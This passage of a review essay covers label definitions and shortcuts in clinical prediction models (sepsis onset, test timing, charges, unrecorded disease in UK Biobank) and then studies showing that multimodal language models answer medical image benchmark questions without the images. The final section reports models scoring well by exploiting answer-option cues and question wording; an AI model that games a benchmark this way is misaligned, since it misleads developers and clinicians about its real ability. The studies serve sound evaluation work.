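| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | Earliest of culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction | 3,881 | 1.7 hours | 0.85 |

A hospital could report an AUROC of 0.85 or 0.94 for the same program making the same predictions. The model was trained on Sepsis-3 labels but had its highest AUROC on SEP-1, perhaps because that definition picks out fewer and more obvious cases. The time when sepsis is counted as starting also matters, since a later start gives the model more time and data.

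The definition of sepsis also affects any test of whether a model detects it before doctors do. Dutta and colleagues found that excluding scores from after the order for a blood culture or antibiotics did not lower the AUROC for Sepsis-3. But Sepsis-3 dates onset from the culture or the antibiotics, so there were few such scores to exclude. When they instead excluded scores from after the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. They conclude that the model did not get significantly worse before recognition, which seems too favorable to the model given the lactate result. Still, 0.75 is well above chance, and the alerts could not have influenced the orders because the hospital had not shown the scores to its doctors.

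The small drop in the four-system study needs the same caution. A patient counted as a Sepsis-3 case there only if a doctor had ordered a culture and the patient had received antibiotics, so the first order and the official onset may often have been close together. At three of the four systems, the median warning time before the first order was at most an hour shorter than before onset. The AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 before any of the orders is therefore better evidence for the second version than the small drop is.

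Even that figure is limited by how cases are defined. If a case requires a culture and antibiotics, a model can score well by predicting that a doctor will soon order them. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated does not count as a case, so the model gets no credit for finding that patient. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that their hospitals were already using the alerts, which might have prompted some of the orders that defined the cases. The rate of sepsis did not change when the second version replaced the first, which makes it less likely that the alerts had a large effect of this kind.

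Predicting the official onset may also be the wrong goal. For *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025), Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues gave 153 clinicians at three medical centers descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. The model in Dutta and colleagues' study gave a median warning of 3.4 hours at the threshold that best balanced missed cases and false alarms. An alert with that much notice could count as early in a validation study and still come hours after these clinicians would have started treatment. Clinicians may be quicker to prescribe antibiotics in a survey than on a busy ward, so the true gap could be smaller.

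### Test times and hospital charges

Models that predict outcomes other than sepsis can also learn from doctors' suspicions. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined 272 kinds of laboratory test in the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each test, they compared two ways of predicting whether a patient would still be alive about three years later. One used the test result, and the other used the hour and day the test was ordered and how recently the patient had last had it.

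The timing predicted survival better than the result for 118 of the 174 tests where either one helped. For the white blood cell count, a common test for infection and other illnesses, the pattern looked like this:

| White blood cell count | Three-year survival |
|---|---|
| Normal, tested at 4 a.m. | 85.4% |
| Abnormally low, tested at 4 p.m. | 93.0% |
| Abnormally high, tested at 4 p.m. | 91.4% |

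A normal result at 4 a.m. was a worse sign than an abnormal one at 4 p.m., because doctors rarely test healthy people in the middle of the night. Night tests are more common among inpatients, but this explained only part of the difference.

For 233 of the 272 tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with the patient's risk of death, regardless of its result. Most of these tests were associated with a higher risk, but 22 were associated with a lower one, including cholesterol tests, which doctors often order at routine checkups. Agniel and colleagues argue that a model can use these patterns if its developers know what they represent. They don't regard the patterns as errors to remove from the data.

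Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well a model could perform using doctors' actions but no measurements of the patient's body. They used data from 42.9 million hospitalizations at 973 US hospitals. The model received basic information such as age and type of insurance, along with the charges from the first calendar day. The charges listed the tests, drugs and procedures the hospital had provided, but the data contained no test results, vital signs or notes.

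| Outcome | AUROC, charges and basic information | AUROC, published model with full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Return within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with full records may get much of their accuracy by picking up on what doctors already suspect. The results are consistent with this but do not prove it. A model could reach the same AUROC by using blood pressure and oxygen levels, because doctors respond to those measurements and the record of their actions therefore contains some of the same information. The models were also tested on different patients. The gap for deaths is larger than it looks, because a model with an AUROC of 0.89 wrongly ranks 11% of pairs made up of one patient who died and one who survived, compared with 5% at 0.95.

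The paper's most useful suggestion is to treat the charges model as a baseline. A developer who claims that a model can guide doctors should show that it does better than one based only on what the doctors have done. Otherwise the model may mislead them. Suppose a doctor suspects a heart attack and orders a troponin test, which detects damage to the heart muscle. The result is normal, and the doctor rules out a heart attack. A model that has learned to associate the order with danger may still report a high risk, and the doctor may then order more tests to find out why.

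Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also propose comparing a model based on doctors' actions with one that reads only scans. If the doctors' actions imply a low risk of a blood clot in the lung but the scan model finds signs of one, either the scan model is wrong or the doctors have missed something, and someone should take another look.

### Late information and early suspicion

Yang and colleagues distinguish two problems that can make a model look more useful than it is. The first is using information that arrives after the prediction would be made, such as a discharge code in a model meant for the first morning. Developers can fix this by giving the model only what staff could see at the time. The second problem remains after this fix. A model that makes a prediction at 9:20 may legitimately use a blood culture order from 9:00, but a doctor placed that order only because they were already worried,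 so good performance at 9:20 is no evidence that the model would have worked at 8:40.

Ramadan and colleagues use the term "label leakage" for discharge codes, while Kamran and colleagues use it for predictions made after doctors have recognized sepsis. These meanings should be kept separate because a doctor's order is a shortcut in a program meant to alert doctors who do not yet suspect sepsis, but not in one that helps them decide which patients with suspected sepsis need intensive care.

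Deleting orders from the inputs is not a complete solution, because a worried nurse may also measure a patient's temperature more often. Yang and colleagues recommend tracing why each input exists and testing the model on data from before a recognition proxy chosen in advance. Every proxy has weaknesses:

| Recognition proxy | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written suspicion | A note that mentions possible infection | Doctors may write it late or not at all |
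| Investigation | Blood culture, lactate test or scan | May be routine screening |
| Treatment | Antibiotics or transfer to intensive care | Comes after the doctor has made a decision |
| Formal record | Diagnosis code | May follow days later |

They therefore advise repeating the test with several proxies. They also warn against using the drop in AUROC to measure how much the model relies on doctors' judgment, because an earlier cut-off changes which patients and scores are in the test. This warning applies to the drop from 0.62 to 0.47, and probably to the lactate result in Dutta and colleagues' study. There, a second measure of accuracy, which depends on how common sepsis is in the sample, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 while the AUROC fell.

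A developer who claims that a model notices deterioration before doctors do needs stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues propose having experts review the record as it stood at fixed times, without knowing what happened later or what the model predicted. Suppose the reviewers see no clear sign of trouble in the 6 a.m. record but see one in the noon record, and the patient's doctor orders a scan at 5 p.m. An alert at 2 p.m. would support the claim, because the sign was already in the record and the doctor had not yet acted on it. An alert at 5 a.m. would be a forecast, because no clear sign was visible yet, and one at 9 a.m. would be impossible to classify. The hospital would have to hide the alerts from its doctors during the study, because an alert that prompted the scan would invalidate the comparison. Yang and colleagues have not tried the method on patient data, and they say researchers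 would need to establish its cost and reliability for each task.

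## Patients whose disease was never tested for or recorded

The test of Epic's second sepsis model at four health systems counted patients as healthy if nobody had noticed their sepsis. The problem is larger for slower diseases, because a person can have diabetes or anemia for years before a doctor records it.

When a model makes its prediction, the case is active and has no label, so developers have to wait for one to appear in the record. Suppose that four people have the same low level of hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, on the same day in 2010:

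| Patient | What happens next | Label in 2011 | Label in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A doctor tests A's blood that month and records anemia | Anemia | Anemia |
| B | B feels well and nobody orders a test | None | None |
| C | A test shows the low value, but a doctor records anemia only in 2014 | None | Anemia |
| D | D moves abroad in 2012 and gets the diagnosis there | None | None |

All four had anemia in 2010. A researcher who assumes patients without a label are healthy would count one case in 2011 and two in 2015. Patient B is an example of selective labeling, C of delayed recognition, and D of incomplete follow-up.

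Many researchers label untested patients as not having the disease. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) explain in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* that the alternative, training only on tested patients, gives a model that may not apply to anyone else. They warn of a feedback loop. If doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk, the records understate how common the disease is in that group. A model trained on those records then gives the group low scores, and doctors who follow the scores test it even less.

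Unequal testing does not always make a model worse for one group. Chang and colleagues prove that if two groups have the same characteristics and the same relationship between those characteristics and disease, a model will rank patients equally well in both, no matter how rarely doctors test one of them. In practice, groups usually differ in at least one of these ways.

Lenders face a similar problem, since they never learn whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) also lists examples from hiring, child welfare and wildlife conservation.

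### Blood tests for everyone in UK Biobank

Measuring how much disease medical records miss requires testing people whom no doctor saw a reason to test. UK Biobank, a research project that enrolled about 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010, did this by analyzing participants' blood at enrollment. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared the results with the medical records of 186,449 participants whose family-doctor records covered at least the year before enrollment.

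They looked for three conditions. For diabetes, they used HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months. For chronic kidney disease, they required two separate blood markers to show poor kidney filtering. For anemia, they used hemoglobin. A condition counted as recorded if the participant had an earlier diagnosis code or self-reported diagnosis or, for diabetes and anemia, a relevant drug.

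| Condition | People with a blood result | In the disease range | Of these, no record | Of those without a record, recorded within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 174,920 | 6,663 | 1,245 (19%) | 81% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 175,209 | 1,967 | 628 (32%) | 55% |
| Anemia | 178,163 | 7,600 | 4,694 (62%) | 31% |

A model that reproduced the anemia record perfectly would have an AUROC of 1 when tested against that record, but only about 0.63 when tested against blood results from enrollment. It would flag only 38% of the people whose hemoglobin was in the anemia range at enrollment. The published counts imply that it would also flag about 21,400 people whose hemoglobin was normal that day, many of them presumably because an old diagnosis stays in the record after treatment.

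Other data suggest that UK Biobank is not unusual. Jeong and colleagues cite an audit in England and Wales in which 30% of people who met the blood-test criteria for moderate or severe kidney disease had no code for it. In five other countries, between 62% and 96% of people with moderate disease had no recorded diagnosis.

### Late diagnoses and lost patients

The delay often occurred despite testing. Family doctors retested most of the participants without a record, from 85% for anemia to 97% for kidney disease. Within a year of the first abnormal result at the family doctor's, 81% of those in the diabetes range had a record, but only 37% of those in the kidney disease range and 38% of those in the anemia range did. Even after a second abnormal result at least 90 days later, only 24% of the people with anemia who still had no record by then got one within the following year.

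Late diagnosis also affects models meant to predict future disease. Among participants whose records first showed diabetes in the year after enrollment, 48% already had HbA1c in the diabetes range when they enrolled, and another 26% were just below it. A model that predicts these diagnoses a year ahead is partly detecting diabetes that a blood test would have shown on the day of the prediction. Among participants first diagnosed two to five years after enrollment, 13% were already in the diabetes range when they enrolled.

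Some patients leave the data before any diagnosis appears. The family-doctor records in the study ended in 2016 or 2017, and the median follow-up was 7.3 years. A standard correction gives extra weight to people who stayed. If half of a group is still being observed after five years, each remaining person counts twice. This works if those who left were like those who stayed, which is doubtful when people change doctors because they are ill. Death is a different problem, because a person who dies with undiagnosed anemia will never get the label. Jeong and colleagues counted such people as negative cases when they trained models to predict later diagnoses.

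Missing records can make diagnosed disease look undiagnosed. When the team repeated the analysis on all UK Biobank participants, many of whom had no linked family-doctor records, the share with a diagnosis recorded within five years fell from 81% to 52% for diabetes and from 31% to 19% for anemia. The shares fell because the researchers could not see many of the diagnoses, not because doctors were slower to make them.

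### The chance of disease and the chance of a record

Let x stand for what the record shows about a patient, such as age and recent visits. If healthy people never get the diagnosis, then

P(record | x) = P(disease | x) × P(record | disease, x)

A model trained on recorded diagnoses estimates the left-hand side. A doctor wants the first factor on the right, and the records alone cannot separate it from the second. In this invented example, two different explanations produce exactly the same records:

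| | Recorded diagnoses | Explanation 1 (disease × recording) | Explanation 2 (disease × recording) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3% | 10% × 30% | 3% × 100% |
| Group B | 4% | 5% × 80% | 8% × 50% |

The disease is twice as common in group A as in group B under the first explanation, but less than half as common under the second. More records of the same kind would not show which explanation is right.

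The error is larger when the model is used to choose which undiagnosed people to test. Suppose the first explanation is true. Of 1,000 people in group A, 100 have the disease and 30 of them have a recorded diagnosis, which leaves 70 hidden cases among the other 970 people, or 7.2%. In group B, 10 hidden cases remain among 960 people, or 1.0%. A model trained on the records would rank group B first for testing, although hidden disease is about seven times as common in group A.

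*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) splits the chance that a disease is recorded into the chance that a doctor tests the patient and the chance that the result then enters the record. For kidney disease and anemia in UK Biobank, the chance that the result entered the record was often the lower of the two.

Jeong and colleagues had blood results for people with and without a diagnosis, so they could measure how much the chance of having a recorded diagnosis varied. Among participants with results in the diabetes range, they used features such as age and recent doctor visits to predict who had a recorded diagnosis, then sorted the participants into ten groups by predicted chance. The share with a recorded diagnosis rose from 20% in the lowest group to 98% in the highest. Part of this pattern arises because people receive more care after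 a diagnosis. Among people with an HbA1c test in the year before enrollment, 99% already had a recorded diagnosis, compared with 39% of those without a test.

Among participants whose anemia was initially unrecorded, doctors recorded it within five years more often in the most deprived fifth than in the least deprived (by 11 percentage points), and more often in non-white than in white participants (by 14 points). Differences in severity did not explain this, and Jeong and colleagues could not determine the cause. A developer who assumed that records always understate disease most in disadvantaged groups would have corrected the anemia data in the wrong direction.

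### Training on records and training on blood results

To see how much harm the missing labels did, Jeong and colleagues trained models on the same inputs with different labels. The inputs came from records made before enrollment and excluded the enrollment blood results. Each model then ranked undiagnosed people who were not in its training data, as if a health service could afford to test only the top 10%.

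Boosted decision tree models found 26% fewer people in the diabetes range when trained on recorded diagnoses instead of blood results. They also found 23% fewer people with kidney disease and 29% fewer with anemia. Finding one case of anemia took 11 tests with the model trained on blood results, 15 with the model trained on records, and 33 with random testing.

Part of this gap may have come from training on different people, because the models trained on blood results used only participants without a diagnosis. In a comparison that used everyone and changed only the labels, models trained on recorded cases alone found 8% to 20% fewer cases than models trained on both recorded cases and those found by blood tests. With logistic regression, the gap was about the same for diabetes and somewhat smaller for anemia. It disappeared for kidney disease, probably because the model trained on blood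 results had only about 500 positive cases and more than 600 inputs. With fewer inputs, the gap for kidney disease was 17%.

The choice of test also determined which anemia model looked best:

| Label used in training | Anemia cases found per 1,000 tests | AUROC, hemoglobin at enrollment | AUROC, diagnosis within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis before enrollment | 64.7 | 0.655 | 0.642 |
| Earlier diagnosis or low hemoglobin | 76.3 | 0.678 | 0.648 |
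| Low hemoglobin at enrollment | 91.6 | 0.710 | 0.634 |
| Diagnosis in the 5 years after enrollment | 67.7 | 0.628 | 0.696 |

The model that was best at predicting later diagnoses had the lowest AUROC for anemia that was already present. It found the second-fewest cases in its top 10%, slightly more than the model trained on earlier diagnoses. A developer who waited five years and scored all four models against new diagnoses would have chosen it over the model that found 35% more cases. Waiting worked better for diabetes, which doctors recorded quickly. The diabetes model trained on later diagnoses found as many cases as the one trained on blood results.

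The model trained on blood results found its extra diabetes cases by selecting most of the non-white participants without a diagnosis for testing. It selected 74% of them, compared with 26% for the model trained on records, and found 89% of the diabetes-range results in that group instead of 32%. About 3% of the group had such a result. Among white participants, it found no more than the other model did. Some of the results in the non-white group may overstate blood sugar, because HbA1c can be higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar.

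### One abnormal value is not a diagnosis

A single abnormal blood result does not establish that someone has a disease. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease only if the abnormality lasts, and they may reasonably decide that a borderline hemoglobin needs no diagnosis. More than half of the participants with unrecorded anemia had hemoglobin less than 0.5 grams per deciliter below the threshold, which is 12 for women and 13 for men.

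UK Biobank measured some participants again in 2012 and 2013. Among those who still had no recorded diagnosis, kidney results remained in the disease range for 43 of 61 people and HbA1c for 10 of 23, but anemia persisted in only 117 of 452 (26%). These figures probably understate how often the abnormalities persisted, because they exclude people who were diagnosed in the meantime and probably had more lasting disease. Even so, many of the 4,694 people with unrecorded anemia probably had a mild or passing problem, so the 62% should not be read as a rate of missed diagnoses.

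The difference between the models grew when only clearly abnormal values counted, whereas it should have shrunk if borderline results explained it. For hemoglobin below 11, the model trained on records found 48% fewer people than the model trained on blood results, and for a stricter HbA1c threshold it found 32% fewer. Doctors also did not record all the serious cases. Among participants with unrecorded anemia whose hemoglobin was at least 2 grams below the threshold, 54% had anemia on record five years later, compared with 23% of the mildest cases.

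UK Biobank volunteers are healthier and less deprived than the general population, so the percentages may differ elsewhere. The study also cannot show whether finding these people earlier would have improved their health.

### Heart attack tests that doctors did not order

Few hospitals have blood results from people nobody chose to test. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) had to judge doctors' decisions without them. They studied 246,265 emergency visits at a large US hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors sent 2.9% of these patients for a stress test or for catheterization, in which a cardiologist looks for a blocked artery from the inside. About 15% of the tested patients then received a stent or bypass surgery, which the researchers counted as a positive test.

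The researchers trained a model to predict positive tests from information available when the patient arrived. It worked well among the tested patients. Tests were positive for 1% of patients in the tenth it rated at lowest risk and 55% in the tenth it rated at highest risk. The researchers estimated that 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved, so doctors were testing many people who were unlikely to benefit.

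Many patients whom the model rated as high-risk had not been tested, and they were harder to judge because their doctors might have had information that the model did not have. If the model's predictions were right, testing the high-risk untested patients in the evaluation data would reveal 2,738 positives, about ten times the 266 that doctors had found. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible. Some patients had an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, which doctors could see but the model had not been given. When the researchers added these recordings to the inputs, the predicted risk fell for all of the highest-risk untested patients. The model, which was trained on tested patients, had therefore overestimated the risk of those whom doctors chose not to test.

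So the researchers counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and late diagnoses of heart damage among the untested patients over the next 30 days. Common guidelines tell doctors to consider testing if the risk of such an event is above 2%. The rate was 1.1% among untested patients overall, but 15.6% in the small group that the model rated as highest risk and 6.8% in the next group. These patients had not received stents, so treatment could not have hidden their risk as it did for pneumonia patients with asthma. The true rates may be higher, because the hospital's data included non-fatal events only if the patient came back to the same health system.

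A doctor might also recognize a likely heart attack but leave the patient untested because an invasive treatment would be too dangerous. The doctor would still normally order an electrocardiogram or a troponin test, which are cheap and safe. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore repeated the analysis on patients who had not had one of these tests, as their doctors had apparently not suspected a heart problem. In the high-risk group, 4.3% of those without an electrocardiogram and 6.6% of those without a troponin test went on to have an event.

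As a final check, the researchers compared emergency shifts on which doctors tested more with those on which they tested less. Patients cannot choose their shift, so arriving on a high-testing one is a little like being randomly assigned to more testing. Across all patients, more testing made no significant difference to health. Among those with the highest predicted risk, the death rate over the following year was about 2.5 percentage points lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest, a reduction of roughly a third.

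That effect seems too large to be due to testing alone. In the paper's Monday-evening example, the highest-testing shifts tested 19.9% of such patients and the lowest 16.8%. If the comparison of deaths used similar shifts, nearly every additional test would have had to prevent a death to explain the effect, so chance or other differences between the shifts probably contributed. The 30-day events are stronger evidence that doctors overlooked some high-risk patients. It is unclear how many, because the paper's estimates of the missing tests range from 16% to nearly 100% of the number doctors already perform.

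### Correcting for missing labels

Positive-unlabeled learning is a set of statistical methods for data in which some patients have a confirmed disease and the rest may or may not have it. The simplest version assumes that everyone with the disease has the same chance, c, of having it recorded. If c is 38%, a patient with a 3% chance of a recorded diagnosis has a 3%/0.38 = 7.9% chance of having the disease.

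Dividing every score by the same number, c, leaves the ranking of patients unchanged, so this correction cannot help a doctor choose whom to test. It is also impossible to work out c from the records alone. As Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) explain in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, few recorded diagnoses can mean that the disease is rare or that doctors seldom record it. Telling which is true requires a further assumption, such as that everyone in some recognizable group of patients has the disease.

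It is also unrealistic to assume that every sick patient has the same chance of having their disease recorded. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) says this assumption is unlikely to hold in many situations, and the survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) points out that whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on their symptoms and their social and economic position.

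Bekker and colleagues let the chance of a recorded diagnosis vary between patients. If sick people with similar characteristics have a 25% chance of being recorded, each recorded case represents, on average, four sick people, three of them unrecorded. In training, the recorded patient counts as a positive case with a weight of 4 and as a negative case with a weight of −3, which cancels out the three sick people wrongly listed as healthy. When the chances are unknown, the method alternates between estimating who is sick and estimating who gets recorded until both estimates stop changing. For this to work, the chance of being recorded must depend on fewer characteristics than the disease does. That is a strong assumption in medicine, where age and symptoms affect both.

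Another approach uses outside knowledge. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, studied 54,746 women in UK Biobank aged 45 or under. Over ten years, 51% had a mammogram, and 3% of those women were diagnosed with breast cancer, which is 1.5% of the whole group. Any number of the untested women could also have had cancer, so the true share could be anywhere between 1.5% and about 50%.

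National statistics suggested that 2% of the women overall had cancer, which implies a rate of about 1% among those never tested. The researchers built the 2% rate into their model. They also assumed that some characteristics affect whether a woman is tested only through her risk of cancer. When they left out the 2% rate, the model's estimates of cancer risk rose and then fell with age, contrary to other evidence, because women tested unusually young tend to be at high risk. Including the rate made the age pattern plausible.

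Among untested women who came to a later visit, 4.1% of those in the highest fifth of predicted risk had a cancer diagnosis during that later period, compared with 1.6% of those in the lowest fifth. This is useful evidence, although it covers only the women who returned. The 2% figure is also limited, because it comes from national statistics, which count only diagnosed cancers.

*Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses the stage of kidney disease at diagnosis to detect undertesting. If doctors usually find the disease late in one group, they probably test that group too rarely. The method estimates how fast the disease progresses and how often each group gets tested, then fills in the diagnoses people would have had if they had been tested as often as the best-monitored group. In data on 123,460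 UK Biobank participants, people with diabetes had ten times the odds of a urine test for kidney disease.

A late diagnosis can also mean that the disease progressed quickly, so the method has to assume it progresses at the same rate in everyone. It also assumes tests are never wrong. In simulations that met both assumptions, the corrected model's predictions for the undertested group were accurate, but the group had 34% more cases than an ordinary model predicted. When the simulated test missed 5% to 10% of cases, the method estimated a progression rate of 65% per period instead of the true 10%. The undertested group then had 20% more cases than the corrected model predicted, and 33% more than the ordinary model predicted.

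On the real data, the correction reduced the excess from 55% to 1% among people without diabetes. But Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues scored the models against diagnoses that their own method had filled in, so the 1% mainly shows that the corrected models match those filled-in diagnoses. Kidney results from the enrollment blood samples would have been a more independent test.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) suggests filling in missing outcomes where experts consistently make the same decision. This could help with patients whom almost no doctor would test, because they have too few results for a model to learn from. It would also copy any mistake that doctors share, such as overlooking the high-risk heart patients who did not even get an electrocardiogram.

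Jeong and colleagues used blood results to test a correction for unrecorded anemia. They took a model trained on recorded diagnoses and adjusted its scores using each person's estimated chance of having a recorded diagnosis. The estimates also relied on the blood results, which identified sick people without a recorded diagnosis. With boosted trees, the correction raised the number of cases found per 1,000 tests from 67 to 81, compared with 90 for a model trained directly on the blood results. With logistic regression, the correction and direct training both found about 74.

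But this correction used blood results from everyone in the training data, which a hospital would not have. When the researchers kept the results for only a random 10% of the training participants, training directly on that sample worked as well as the correction did for diabetes and kidney disease, and slightly better for anemia (66 cases per 1,000 tests compared with 62). A hospital that can afford to test a random sample of its patients may therefore do best to train the model on those results, keeping some aside to check it.

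## Language models that answer X-ray questions without the X-ray

Many language models now accept images as well as text, so a user can upload a chest X-ray and ask whether it shows pneumonia. Developers measure this skill with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with recorded answers. Sourget and colleagues blacked out the lungs on X-rays to see whether a network could still detect disease. Researchers can run a similar test on a language model by asking it the questions without the image.

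### Accuracy without images

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, four leading models of the time, on six benchmarks. The three medical benchmarks were VQA-RAD (yes-or-no questions about radiology images), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert-level questions with clinical images). The other three covered academic subjects and videos. Each model answered the questions with the images and again without them. The prompts were the same both times, so they told the model to use the image even when it was missing.

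On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy when the images were missing. The researchers call this share the mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

For example, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 877 of the 2,000 MedXpertQA-MM questions (43.9%) without images. It scored 65.5% with images, so its mirage score was 43.9 / 65.5, or 67%.

The mirage score is not corrected for lucky guesses. These questions have five options, so random guessing would get 20% right. Subtracting 20 points from both accuracy figures gives 23.9 / 45.5, or 53%. Guessing inflates the score more on yes-or-no questions. If a model gets 70% of them right with images, guessing alone would give a mirage score of 50 / 70, or 71%.

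Counts in the paper by Asadi and colleagues put Gemini 3 Pro at 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM without images and 77.8% with them. The gain of 39.9 points is larger than the score without images, which doesn't fit their statement elsewhere in the paper that every model scored more without images than it gained from adding them.

### A text-only model that outscored radiologists

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays from four US health systems. Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model, with 3 billion parameters and no ability to process images, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public questions and answers. They then tested it on questions that the benchmark's creators had kept private. The model beat all the leading image-reading models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

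The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so its training data is unlikely to have included the questions. The small model must have learned patterns from the training questions that also held in the private ones. The researchers did not identify these patterns, which may include how common each finding is, how question writers phrase correct answers, and which wrong answers they tend to offer. The comparison favored the small model because it had been trained on 100,000 questions from the same source. The result shows that a model can get a top score on ReXVQA without reading X-rays, but it does not show that radiologists read them badly.

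In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested specific cues on other medical benchmarks. In 306 questions whose correct answer was noticeably longer or more detailed than the rest, they edited the options to remove the difference without changing the image or the correct answer. Accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points. It fell by 3.5 points when they removed wrong answers with giveaway words such as "always" or "never", and by 4.8 points when they removed cases where only the correct answer mentioned details such as a location or direction.

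After the edits for length, models chose the edited wrong answers 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong answers 2.9 points less often. This suggests that the wording itself influenced the models' choices, rather than the edits simply making the questions harder.

### Telling a model to guess

Benchmark developers often check for such cues by telling a model that the image is missing, asking for its best guess, and removing the questions it gets right. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with leaving out the image without telling the model. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks they tried when they told it to guess. On MMMU-Pro, a general academic benchmark, leaving out the image without saying so gave higher accuracy in 23 subjects, lower accuracy in 5, and the same accuracy in 2.

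The researchers suggest that a model reasons cautiously from the text when told to guess, but also uses patterns learned from similar questions when it behaves as if it had an image. They did not examine the model's internal workings, and the comparison covered only one model. The instruction to guess also asked for a written reason, which could itself have changed the answers.

The usual check can miss questions that a model can answer without the image. A better control is to send the model exactly the same prompt with and without the image. This control matters most for public benchmarks, which may have been in the models' training data. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images.

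### 175 questions that need an image

Questions about medical images often come with a patient's history, which may be enough for a diagnosis. To reduce this problem, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, selected 175 *New England Journal of Medicine* image quiz questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. Many ask only for the diagnosis. Each question has five options, so guessing would get 20% right.

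| Model | Without image | With image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| OpenAI o3 | 37.7% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 67.4% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 33.7% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 46.3% |

GPT-4o scored lowest without images because it usually declined to answer, which is what a doctor would want. The benchmark counted each refusal as an error.

The researchers then changed the answer options to find out how the other models beat chance. Shuffling the options lowered GPT-5's accuracy without images from 37.7% to 32.0%, so the original order may have helped a little. Replacing all four wrong answers with answers from unrelated questions lowered its accuracy to 20%, the same as guessing.

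GPT-5 had therefore been using information from the original wrong answers. It may have memorized the whole set of options from its training data, or the correct answer may have been easy to guess because it resembled the others. For example, if the options are bacterial, viral and fungal pneumonia, a blood clot and a broken rib, a pneumonia is a good guess even without the image, because question writers usually choose wrong answers close to the right one.

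With the image, the same change raised GPT-5's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%. The model did use the images, since only a model given the image could easily rule out the unrelated answers.

In another test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a previously wrong answer correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 81% to 48%. They interpret the drop as a sign of fragile visual reasoning, though they acknowledge that the new images may have been harder. But a model that ignored the image would have kept giving the old answer and been wrong nearly every time. These models got about half right, so they must often have changed their answers to fit the new image.

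### Using the patient's history

A written history contains real medical evidence that a radiologist would want to know. For example, fever and a productive cough make pneumonia more likely. On a second set of questions, from the medical journal *JAMA*, GPT-5 scored 86.6% with images and 82.9% without. Clinicians who reviewed that set judged that the text was enough to answer most of its questions. A high score without images is therefore not a sign of cheating, but it does mean that the test is a weak measure of the ability to read images.

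A model that answers correctly without an image may still use the image when it has one, just as a doctor might guess pneumonia from the symptoms and still study the X-ray before deciding. Asadi and colleagues accept this, but they argue that these benchmarks exist to measure visual understanding, and that a model should ask for a missing image instead of answering.

How much a model relies on an image can depend on the text that comes with it. *ModaLens* (2026) tested a medical model on 3,199 cases from 293 patients, with and without the written report and the image:

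| Information besides the question | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Report and image | 93.1% | 90.8% |
| Report only | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Image only | 77.3% | 47.9% |
| Neither | 84.6% | 50.0% |

The correct answer was "yes" in 84.6% of cases, so a model could reach that accuracy by always answering yes. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on "yes" cases and "no" cases, so guessing gives 50%. By that measure, the model learned nothing useful from the image alone. In a related test that swapped the images, the model changed its answers more often when it had no report, although the opposite was true for two of the findings. The image seems to have influenced its answers more when it had less text, but the model didn't necessarily interpret it correctly.

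Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain mathematically why training may not force a model to look at the image. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. H stands for entropy, a measure of the uncertainty that remains about the answer. With the usual loss function for language models,

lowest loss without V − lowest loss with V = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

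If the image always settles a yes-or-no question, a model that reads it perfectly can have an average loss of 0. A model that ignores the image has an average loss of at least 0.69 if the text gives no clue to the answer, and at least 0.33 if the text makes one answer 90% likely. The more the text reveals, the less a model can lower its loss by learning to read the image. These figures are for the best possible model of each kind and do not show which kind training will produce.

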